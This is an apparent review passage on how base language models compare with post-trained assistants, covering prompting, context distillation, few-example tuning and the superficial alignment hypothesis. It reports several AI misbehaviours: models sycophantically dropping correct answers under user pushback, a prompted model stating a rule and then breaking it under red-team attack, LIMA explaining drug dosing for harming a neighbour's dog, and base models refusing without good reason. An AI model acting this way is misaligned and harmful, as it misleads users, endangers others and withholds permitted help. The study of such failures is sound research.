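Helping someone also involves taking account of what they say. One way a model can do this badly is through sycophancy, where it drops a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through 13 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from five families. Two of the families, Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3, share a base model, so the study covered four base models.

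The models answered multiple-choice questions, with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B" in front. Yao and colleagues measured how far a model's own answer was ahead of the suggested one, and how much of that lead the claim removed:

gap = ln p(own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim.

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's suggested answer 10%. The gap in log probability is ln 8, or 2.08, so a claim that shifts it by 1 toward the suggestion doesn't change the model's answer. If the probabilities are 50% and 30%, the gap is only 0.51, and the same claim does change the answer. Post-training greatly increased these gaps. A post-trained model can therefore change its answer less often than its base model while giving the user's claim the same weight.

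Base models already took account of who was speaking, as measured by push. For instance, a professor's statement moved them more than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons of this kind on four sets of questions, and the released models agreed with their base models on the direction of the difference in 196 of 200 cases. The differences were small in the base models, where a professor's statement moved the model only about one unit more than a bare mention of the option. Post-training raised this gap to between two and four units in three model families.

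The results were different in conversation, where the user replied to each answer, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Yao and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by how certain the model had been. The base models gave up at most 20% of their correct answers in each group, except for Qwen2.5 in its two least certain groups. The released models gave up more than half in the least certain group, and between 6% and 52% even in the most certain. This tendency was already present after instruction tuning, so reinforcement learning alone can't be the cause.

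When the user named a wrong alternative, post-trained models switched to it 61 to 100% of the time, compared with 12 to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. Base models switched too. The Llama 3.1 base model did so on about half the questions, regardless of its earlier confidence.

These results suggest that pretraining teaches a model to use what speakers say as evidence, and that post-training adds a tendency to go along with the person it is talking to. This tendency makes the assistants worse here, but some responsiveness to the user is part of being helpful. The base models may have kept their answers partly because they gave less weight to an objection in a conversational format. Yao and colleagues had to leave out OLMo 2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. However, they ran every model both with and without a chat template, and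 found that the template neither created nor removed the behaviour.

The study can't show how often base models attempt a task, because every question ended with "Answer:" and the main measurement compared only the probabilities of the answer letters. In runs with models of up to 72 billion parameters, larger base models were only slightly more certain of their answers, and claims influenced models of every size.

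### From internal knowledge to default behaviour

Nguyen also examined the OLMo base model layer by layer, using a method that converts the activations at each layer into word probabilities as if the network ended there. The bias towards the harmless task reached 0.31 about nine-tenths of the way through, but the final layers cancelled most of it, leaving 0.10 at the output. Measuring only the inner layers would therefore greatly overestimate the model's preference. After DPO, the bias peaked at about 0.60 and was still 0.40 at the output.

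A base model's representation of a helpful speaker could be lost in the same way, or could have little influence when nothing in the prompt calls for it. Finding the representation is good evidence that some prompt or small adjustment would bring out helpful behavior, but how often that behavior appears without either can only be measured from what the model writes. Steering could still help test the effect of size. If larger base models are closer to being helpful by default, they should need weaker steering to answer plain requests. Neither steering study tested this on base models that differed only in size.

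Even a very capable assistant can stop responding as an assistant when the chat template is missing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 "Please write me a poem about cats" without the template. It closed the quotation mark and then wrote the technical details of a Python notebook, as though the request had been a line in a file.

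## Getting help from a base model by prompting alone

A base model has no built-in assistant turn, but a user can create one in the prompt. The shortest way is to put "Q:" before a question and "A:" after it. Researchers have also tried prompts of up to several thousand words, with examples of an assistant responding to users, and compared the results with those of post-trained models.

### Fourteen invented conversations

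Askell and colleagues ran the first systematic test at Anthropic in 2021. Two team members wrote 14 conversations, about 4,600 words in total, between a person and an assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. They wrote the text before building any tests and did not try to optimise it. The team then put it before requests to seven base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The models shared a design and had each trained on 400 billion tokens from the same mix of text, so they differed mainly in size.

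For the first measurement, the team wrote about 200 requests, each with a better and a worse reply, to test helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a few other qualities. A model got an item right if the better reply had the higher value of

ln [P(reply | request) / P(reply)],

which measures how much the request raises the probability of the reply. This makes replies of very different lengths easier to compare. Without the prompt, larger models did somewhat better than smaller ones. With it, scores were higher and rose faster with size. They improved even on harmlessness, although none of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request.

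The result without the prompt partly supports the assumption, since size alone helped. But Askell and colleagues did not try to separate good behaviour from general ability, and a model that knows more will more often recognise a false reply. It can also favour the better of two replies without being likely to write either.

Without the prompt, toxicity rose steadily with model size. Each model wrote 25 continuations for each of 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, and an automatic detector scored the results. The prompt lowered toxicity, and after toxic openings it lowered it more in the larger models. However, the prompted models also received an explicit request for a non-toxic completion, and the assistant's reply began by calling the completion non-harmful, so the 14 conversations may account for only part of the reduction.

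The team also had to stop the models from writing the person's next message. These messages were typically thanks for a great answer, and they lowered the toxicity scores more than the prompt did.

Contractors chatted with two models at a time and chose the more helpful and honest reply, making about 6,000 comparisons in all. With the full prompt, they preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 200-million-parameter model 84% of the time, but to the 13-billion-parameter model only 55% of the time. Askell and colleagues suspect that the contractors, who had an incentive to work fast, could not tell the two largest models apart.

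This test excluded unprompted models because they were "very unlikely to keep to the format of the dialogue" or to stop in the right place. That was sensible, but it means the human comparisons show only how size improves a model already prompted to act as an assistant.

DeepMind found much the same with its Gopher model. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports three responses to the question "What am I thinking?" asked on its own: a first-person story about waking from a dream, something like a blog post about films, and a list of further questions. A prompt that described Gopher's role and started a conversation made it a passable chat partner. It could explain which strains of E. coli are dangerous, but it also confidently and wrongly stated that Naomi Osaka had won the 2021 US Open. As model size grew, toxicity again rose without the prompt but tended to fall slightly with it.

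The DeepMind team also trained Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue selected from its web data. Across 1,400 ratings, people preferred this version to the original 50% of the time when both had the prompt. This suggests that training on more dialogue adds little to a good prompt. It doesn't show that a prompt can replace instruction tuning, because the extra data was conversation from the web rather than good answers written for training.

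A prompt is also a weak safeguard. When other researchers attacked the prompted Gopher with automatically generated questions, some of its replies contained a statement that the instructions prohibited a behaviour, followed by that behaviour. Askell and colleagues had a related worry about honesty, that a model imitating an honest-seeming assistant may imply that it can book a flight, because a human assistant could.

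### Training the prompt into the model

The 14 conversations left room for only about 1,500 of the 8,192 tokens that Anthropic's models could process at once. One solution would be to train the model on the prompt, but this has a different effect from having the model read it. Suppose the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. After reading the list, a model predicts that 64 comes next. Training on the list instead teaches the model that texts often count up from 1, which doesn't make it likely to start a new text with 64.

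Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would have behaved with it. The loss is

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)),

where C is the prompt, X is a text that could follow it, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. The loss reaches zero when the new model, reading X alone, assigns the same probabilities as the original model does after reading C.

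They placed the prompt before many texts, half of them ordinary pretraining data and half Stack Exchange questions with the answers labelled as the assistant's. At every position in each text, they saved the largest model's 50 most likely tokens and their probabilities. They then trained models of every size to match these probabilities, grouping all other tokens into one category. The smaller models therefore learned from a larger model as well as from the prompt, so the distilled models are a poor test of the effect of size.

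The distilled models behaved much like the prompted ones, though contractors preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time. Context distillation is a form of post-training because it changes the model's parameters, so a distilled model is no longer a base model.

At Anthropic, prompting served mainly as a first step. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues started with the distilled 52-billion-parameter model because they had no other assistant. They collected their first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons by having people choose between its replies, then used these comparisons to train better models. Anthropic had dropped this step by the end of that year. *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains that the step brought little benefit compared with reinforcement learning, and that the base models had also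 improved.

The method has since returned in a different form. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the model write its own response y to a request x without the prompt. At each token they then minimise

KL(p_θ(· | x, y so far) ‖ p_teacher(· | C, x, y so far)),

where the teacher is a model that does see the prompt. The two distributions have swapped places, so the loss now penalises the model for writing tokens that the prompted teacher finds unlikely. The model also learns from its own mistakes instead of from text that someone else wrote.

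On medical questions, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 68.4% correctly without a specialised prompt and 72.2% with one. The older kind of distillation raised this to 75.2%, and the new kind to 76.7%. This model had already been through post-training, so the experiment shows how well a model can absorb a prompt through training, but not how a base model behaves. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that giving a distilled model its original prompt again often lowers its performance, even on problems it can solve without the prompt.

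### Three examples in the right style

Two years after Anthropic's test, Lin and colleagues showed that a much shorter prompt could make a base model much more helpful. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011-token prompt before every request. The prompt briefly describes a helpful, honest and safe assistant, then gives three questions with answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers are friendly and well organised, and in the last one the assistant declines to help and suggests talking to someone trusted.

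GPT-4 scored the responses to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5. The table shows the scores for helpfulness.

| | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 70B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, headings only | 3.05 | 3.70 | – |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.32 | – | – |
| Base model, examples retrieved for each request | 3.98 | – | – |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.72 | 4.57 |
| Official post-trained model | 4.10 | 4.50 | 4.36 |

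The base models with URIAL scored higher than their post-trained versions in all three cases. When the average also included clarity, accuracy, depth, engagement and safety, the smaller Llama model scored slightly lower than its post-trained version, at 4.33 to 4.47. The jump from plain examples to URIAL shows how much style mattered to the judge. Lin and colleagues modelled that style on ChatGPT, whose answers people tend to like, so the prompt relies on a style that post-training produced.

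URIAL was designed after a comparison of the token choices of base and post-trained models. The post-trained Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters answered 1,000 requests with greedy decoding. At each position, the base model received the request and the answer so far, and ranked the possible next tokens. It ranked the post-trained model's token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. In three pairs of models, only 5 to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Most of these tokens concerned style or caution, such as "However", "cannot" and "Here", and they were more common near the start of an answer.

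Lin and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining. The comparison is good evidence for the second claim. But the base model was always predicting the next token of an answer that the post-trained model had already begun, and text that starts with "Thank you for asking! The" is already likely to continue as an answer. The small share of differing tokens also understates their effect. In an answer of 200 tokens, 22.3% is about 45 places where the base model would have chosen another token. These places are concentrated near the start, where the choice of token affects whether the text becomes an answer at all, and a different choice at the first of them could turn the whole text into a list of questions.

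### Examples chosen for each request

A few months before URIAL, Han tried choosing different examples for each request from a collection of 9,716 requests with answers from ChatGPT. A search program found the requests most similar to the new one, and an average of 9.4 of these went into the prompt with their answers, the closest match last.

The Llama 2 base model with 13 billion parameters won 11.4% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003 when prompted directly, and 78.4% when its prompt included relevant examples of answered requests. The post-trained model of the same size won 84.1%. The base model with 70 billion parameters won 88.5% with relevant examples in its prompt. With randomly chosen examples, the 13-billion-parameter base model still won 62.9%, so most of its gain came from being shown answered requests of any kind, and a smaller part from their relevance.

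The results also varied from one sample to the next. When asked for a poem about the first ten elements, one per line, the smaller model wrote a rhyming poem on one attempt and a bare list on another. When a user asked for a brutal insult with swearing, both models sometimes declined politely and sometimes complied. Han suspects this came from the retrieved examples, in which ChatGPT had refused some requests and answered others.

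### How close prompting comes to post-training

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on few models and mostly on single questions. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison to nine pairs of models, including GPT-4 and its unreleased base model. It uses MT-Bench, a test in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 grades both answers out of 10. The table shows seven of the pairs.

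| Model | First answer: base with URIAL | First answer: post-trained | Follow-up: base with URIAL | Follow-up: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
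| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompted base model won on the first answer in only two of the nine pairs, and Lin and colleagues had used both pairs in their own test. It lost on the follow-up in all nine. *RIDE* (2025), which picks and restyles examples more systematically, reports that a prompted base model beat its post-trained version on three sets of requests. But that model was also version 0.1 of Mistral 7B. The next version was evidently post-trained better, and URIAL scored more than a point below it, so the early wins may be due as much to weak post-training as to strong prompts.

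Zhao and colleagues also found that part of URIAL's success came from the decoding settings. Lin and colleagues had used greedy decoding with a penalty on tokens that had already appeared. With these settings, version 0.2 of the Mistral base model scored 6.61 without examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. More random sampling made the base model much worse but barely affected the post-trained model. The penalty could help simply by discouraging the model from repeating the question.

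Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of the examples matter. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the first-answer score was 6.25 with no examples and 6.95 with all three. Three answers without their questions gave 6.83, most of the benefit. Three questions without answers gave 4.48, much worse than no examples. One would expect this of a model that imitates its corpus, because a prompt full of unanswered questions looks like the start of a longer list. Pairing each question with an answer to a different kind of question lowered the score further, to 3.73.

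Adding more good examples to the prompt raised scores at first, but they levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, and the Llama model got slightly worse beyond 100. Choosing examples carefully helped more. Adding just one, the best of 100 candidates, raised Llama's score from 6.95 to 7.61, compared with 8.27 for the post-trained model. Zhao and colleagues also used the same examples for instruction tuning. With 3 to 30 examples, prompting gave better first answers from Llama, and tuning needed about 2,000 or more to catch up. Tuning did better on the follow-ups at every number of examples.

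### Long conversations and long prompts

The base model handles follow-up questions poorly because a prompt made of single questions and answers resembles a text in which nobody asks a follow-up. Adding more such examples lowered the follow-up score further, even below that of the base model with no examples. When Zhao and colleagues extended URIAL's three examples to two exchanges each, the Llama model's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, and the best prompt they tried reached 6.71. The post-trained version of the model scored 7.73. The weakness therefore comes partly from the prompt, but a user would have to anticipate the form of the conversation to avoid it. Instruction tuning improved answers to follow-up questions even when the training examples contained none.

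Prompt length was once an equally serious limit. Han's examples took up to 3,000 of the 4,096 tokens that Llama 2 could read, which left about 1,000 for the answer. Llama 3.1 can read 128,000 tokens, so a prompt as long as URIAL's takes up very little of that space. Reusing a fixed prompt also takes little computation, because a program can store the computations for it. Retrieved examples differ for every request, so the model has to process them each time.

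Lin and colleagues did not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for post-training, and they expected that coding, mathematics and work as an agent would still need post-training. Prompting also works less well outside English. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, tested a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque. On a five-point scale, it scored 2.98 with a prompt that added only a space for the answer, 3.99 with a translated URIAL prompt and 4.57 after instruction tuning.

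### What size adds to a prompt

Ponce and Etchegoyhen also compared small and medium-sized models in English, using one of each size from Llama 3 and from EuroLLM, a family built for European languages. The scores, out of 5, are averages over helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement.

| | 1 to 1.7 billion parameters | 8 to 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, request and a space for the answer | 1.83 | 3.62 |
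| Base model, URIAL | 2.83 | 4.06 |
| Post-trained model | 3.74 | 4.45 |

The paper concludes that smaller models benefit less from examples in the prompt, but its scores show something slightly different. URIAL added 1.00 point for the small models and only 0.44 for the larger ones. The small models started so low that they were still 0.91 behind their post-trained versions, while the larger ones were only 0.39 behind. With a good prompt, a larger model ends up closer to an assistant, but it doesn't necessarily gain more from the prompt. The scale's upper limit of 5 also leaves a strong model less room to gain.

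The top row of the table is the strongest evidence for the assumption in this group of studies. When the prompt added only a space for the answer, the larger base models scored almost twice as high as the small ones. The small models often failed completely, with 23.75% of responses from the small Llama model and 37% from the small EuroLLM either containing unrequested computer code or running on until the length limit. But even a space for the answer signals that an answer comes next, and the small and large models also differed in how their developers had trained them.

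Lin and colleagues' scores allow a rough comparison between the effects of size and prompting. With only headings in the prompt, increasing Llama 2 from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters raised its helpfulness score from 3.05 to 3.70. Giving the smaller model the URIAL prompt, which is a thousand tokens long and takes little effort to write, raised its score more, to 4.22.

Larger models seem to need less prompting. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 4.60 for helpfulness with one URIAL example, nearly as high as with three. When Anthropic cut its prompt from 14 conversations to one, the 13-billion-parameter model's performance fell slightly more than the 52-billion-parameter model's, though the difference was too small to mean much. Even a single example contains a request followed by a helpful reply, and none of these studies shows that a large enough model would be helpful without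 one.

Responding better to context also does not always help the user. In both Anthropic's and DeepMind's models, toxicity rose with size when the prompt was only the opening of a text, but no longer rose when the prompt set up a polite assistant. The larger models probably followed their context more closely in both cases, and the people who wrote the prompt supplied the politeness.

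## How much further training it takes

Further training changes the model once, so it doesn't have to be repeated with every request as a prompt does. Researchers have looked for the smallest amount of training that makes a base model helpful, first by using fewer examples and later by leaving out parts of the examples that had seemed essential.

### A thousand examples

The best-known attempt to measure this came from Meta. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with people. In the invented corpus of question lists, forum threads and answer pages, post-training would make the model write answer pages more often but add nothing to what it can write on them. If the hypothesis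 is right, a small set of examples should be enough to make the model helpful.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes an experiment that trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 requests with responses, about 750,000 tokens. The researchers took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The requests varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. A filter removed Stack Exchange answers that used the first person or mentioned other answers, because these are typical of forum threads.

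Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new requests. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as the other assistant's in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. They also tended to prefer LIMA's responses to those of a model trained from the same base on 52,000 examples. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and found that 44 met the request.

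Training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples barely changed its helpfulness ratings. Adding a few examples of a new kind helped a lot. LIMA's training set contained no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in live chats. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations and trained it again, it failed on 1 of 46 turns.

As LIMA trained longer, its responses improved even though it became worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers it had not seen. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose the final version by the quality of its responses to 50 test requests instead of by its prediction loss.

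LIMA was less reliable than a commercial product. Its training set had only 13 examples of declining a harmful request, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog, it recommended a drug and explained the dosing. The study shows how well a large base model can perform after training on 1,000 examples. It does not compare LIMA with LLaMA before this training, so it does not show how often the base model would have helped without it.

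### What the examples do not teach

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that tests like LIMA's mostly reward style. They trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 grade-school math problems. The math-trained copy got 46.5% of new problems of this type right, while the LIMA-trained copy got 14.7%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy's 84.4% of the time and the math-trained copy's only 0.24%.

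They then trained models on growing numbers of examples and sorted the mistakes. About 100 examples were enough to remove most of the formatting errors, but errors in reasoning kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. Across mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps, performance P followed a power law in the number of examples D,

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b is a constant fitted for each model and task. Models with 70 billion parameters did better than their smaller relatives at every number of examples, and sometimes improved faster as well.

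This is strong evidence against the claim that a few examples bring out everything a model can do. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they make a model helpful, because a LIMA-trained model that explains a problem in a friendly way but gets it wrong has still attempted it. The judge's preference for those wrong answers is more troubling, because most studies of prompting and light training rely on similar judges.

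Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether post-training can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3's training text ended, and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. They first trained one version of the model in multi-step reasoning, using only older facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| How the model received the news | Base: direct | Base: two-step | Reasoning-trained: direct | Reasoning-trained: two-step |
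|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Training on the events | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| The event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

Training on the events taught the model new facts, so a model's knowledge does not come entirely from pretraining. But the base model got only 49% of the direct questions right even with the event in its prompt. Many of its failures therefore had little to do with missing knowledge, and training on older facts removed most of them.

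Part of the dispute comes from the hypothesis being vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* makes it measurable by asking how short a computer program can be if it has access to the model and must reach a given score. For a task T, a target score δ and a model's parameters θ, the complexity is

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ on T using θ.

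The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters, all in compressed form. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest such program, so the measured lengths are upper limits. Three base models alone scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on grade-school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, which has 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. Both sides can therefore be right, because a tiny amount of information brings out most of the ability, but the last few points may need far more.

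Post-training made the same abilities much easier to reach. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score and 25 million to reach its best score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. After post-training, going beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Some of this drop may be because Olmo 3's post-training included training data for both tests.

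The same debate extends to reinforcement learning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues for the strongest form of the hypothesis, that no post-training can bring out an ability that pretraining did not supply. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model more likely to do what it already can from training that expands what it can do. One way to tell them apart is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. If it eventually solves everything the trained model solves, the training only made success more frequent.

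Earlier studies found roughly this for mathematics. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, report an exception for questions that require one search to learn what to search for next. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 of 100 questions. After reinforcement learning it solved 81, gaining five and losing one. If each of those six changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The original model had also already been instruction-tuned. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains over the base model with up to 256 attempts. In that study, a teacher's guidance on a few problems produced the first successes that training could reward.

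These disputes concern hard problems, where the model may lack the ability entirely. For ordinary requests, there is a more basic uncertainty about what the examples in a set like LIMA's contribute.

### Training on answers alone, or on one task

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed parts of the training to see how much was needed. They used two base models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and an early OLMo. OLMo's developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining, but this can't be checked for Llama 2 because its corpus is not public. For comparison, they gave each model ordinary instruction tuning on the 1,030 LIMA examples. An AI judge then compared the tuned model's responses with those of other versions on requests from the AlpacaEval test, and the researchers corrected the results for the judge's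 bias toward long responses. A version as good as the instruction-tuned model would win 50% of the time.

| Training data | Llama 2 win rate (%) | OLMo win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 1,030 responses without their requests | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| 571 poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
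| 1,000 recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

In response tuning, the second row of the table, an empty space replaced every request, and the models minimised

−ln p(response | empty request).

Models trained without seeing which response belonged to which request nearly matched models that had seen the pairs. Hewitt and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. The labels "user" and "assistant" in the training format might have cued the model to answer requests, but with the labels "A" and "B", Llama 2 still won 41.8% of comparisons with the models that had seen the pairs. The responses might also have revealed the requests, since about a tenth began by restating them, but after GPT-4 rewrote those responses, OLMo won 43.3%.

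A better explanation is that the base models could already match responses to requests. For pairs of unrelated examples, Hewitt and colleagues checked whether

p(right response | request) > p(response to another request | request).

The Llama 2 base model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to a different instruction in 80.4% of pairs, and the instruction-tuned version did so in 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. A base model can pass this test and still not answer a user's question, because it may give both responses a much lower probability than a list of further questions.

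An invented example shows how training on answers could be enough. Suppose that after a question about bread, a model assigns relative weights of 60 to more questions, 1 to good baking advice and 0.001 to an explanation of the moon landing. If training makes every kind of answer 1,000 times more likely, the weights become 60, 1,000 and 1. The model now gives baking advice about 94% of the time, although nothing in this training linked bread to baking advice.

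The results from the narrow tasks are more surprising, because the responses in their training data would be wrong for almost every other request. When asked how the US states got their names, a model trained only on poems explained in ordinary prose that the names come from geographical features and early settlers. The mathematics-trained model also answered such questions normally, but often ended with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. It used the full style of those examples only for requests that resembled them.

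The poetry-trained Llama 2 won 22.9% of its comparisons. The paper's introduction gives 23.7%, but in the results table that figure belongs to the mathematics-trained model. Only the chess-trained model failed, answering almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because games nearly always open with one of a few moves. The chess data also differed in that its prompts gave only the players' ratings, while the other four datasets pair a request in words with a suitable response.

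Developers who adapt a base model to one narrow task may therefore end up with a general assistant. Hewitt and colleagues advise them to test its safety as they would test a chatbot's.

### Three rules written by hand

Hewitt and colleagues then did without training altogether. They wrote three rules that give each possible next token w a score, and combined the resulting probabilities with the base model's:

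p(w | text so far) = p_base(w | text so far) × p_rules(w | text so far) ÷ Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Apart from this rescaling, a score of s multiplies a token's probability by e^s.

The first rule makes the response increasingly likely to end. After n tokens, the end-of-text token gets a score of 15n/250, which makes it about 20 times as likely after 50 tokens and about 160,000 times as likely after 200. The second rule changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts throughout the response. Eight become less likely: "I" and the angle bracket in two forms each, the vertical bar, "We", "What" and "should". The brackets and bar are part of the labels that mark the turns, and the base model tended to use words such as "I" and "should" in refusing requests for no good reason. The other seven, which are symbols for lists and headings, an indent, a line break and an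 exclamation mark, become 2.7 times as likely. The third rule cuts the probability of any token already in the response to about 22% of its former value.

With these rules, the Llama 2 base model won 24.4% of its comparisons with the instruction-tuned model, slightly more than after training on any of the narrow tasks. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the rule about ending, 14.3% without the one about repetition and 16.3% without the 15 token changes.

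The rules contain no facts and do not depend on what the user asked, so whatever made the answers relevant must already have been in the base model. This is better evidence than the finding behind URIAL that base and post-trained models mostly choose the same tokens. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but the other 5% could still be very hard to work out. Their rules show that at least part of the difference between base and post-trained models is simple to describe.

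But a difference that is simple to describe can have a large effect on behaviour, and making the model larger would not necessarily remove it. For example, the rules make the word "I" about 150 times less likely. People use "I" constantly, and each time a writer did, the loss of a model following this rule would be almost 5 nats higher. Documents also seldom end after 200 tokens just because someone's question has been answered. More pretraining would therefore push a model away from these rules, even though they make it more helpful.

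Much of the gap remained even with the rules. The model still lost about three-quarters of its comparisons, and Hewitt and colleagues describe only one of the three answers they print, an explanation of kickball, as really good. They had adjusted the rules by hand on 56 practice requests, so the rules reflect what they learned about the base model's recurring faults. Every prompt also marked where the assistant's turn began, which a plain request does not. Both models had 7 billion parameters, so the experiments can't show whether the gap is narrower in a larger model.

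### Size and tuning together

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) varied model size in an earlier study, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They trained a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on 62 existing datasets rewritten as instructions, and called the result FLAN. They sorted the datasets into 12 types of task, such as translation and reading comprehension, and always tested FLAN on a type it had not trained on. With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

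Wei and colleagues repeated the instruction tuning at five model sizes. It improved performance on new types of task for the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity, while the larger models had enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general. When they trained the largest model on the same tasks without the instructions, it did much worse on new ones.

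That last result seems to conflict with response tuning, which worked without any requests. The difference may come from the data. Many of FLAN's tasks have answers of a word or two, such as "yes" or "positive", which show little about how to respond to people. LIMA's responses are full answers, and a base model can often infer the kind of request from them.

Other experiments do not support a fixed minimum size. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) describes T0, which was trained much like FLAN and improved on new tasks with only 3 billion or 11 billion parameters. T0's base model had learned to fill gaps in text before it learned to continue text, and T0's instructions, written by 36 contributors, were more varied than FLAN's. Either difference could explain why smaller models benefited. Human judges also found a model with 1.3 billion parameters more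 helpful after InstructGPT's training, though that training covered the same kinds of request as the test.

Size therefore affects what a given amount of training achieves, but the threshold depends on the model and the data. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) suggests that larger base models may need less instruction tuning before reinforcement learning can take over, although it tested only a 1-billion-parameter model. None of these results shows that instruction tuning is unnecessary. Wei and colleagues considered their 137-billion-parameter base model unsuitable for natural instructions without this tuning, so they tested it with GPT-3's prompts instead.

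### Models that learned from old books

Text from today's web may contain chatbot conversations, which could make a base model trained on it unusually easy to turn into an assistant. Two models from 2026 largely avoid this problem because their pretraining text is at least about a century old.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Modern instruction data would have given it modern facts and manners, so they made requests and responses from old books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias and collections of poems and fables. An entry in a letter-writing manual, for example, already pairs a need with a text that meets it.

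This did not produce the assistant talkie's developers wanted, so they created synthetic requests for summaries, information and conversation, and had talkie respond. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses, and the developers used direct preference optimization to train talkie towards the better ones. On requests kept aside for testing, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The developers then did a final round of instruction tuning on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

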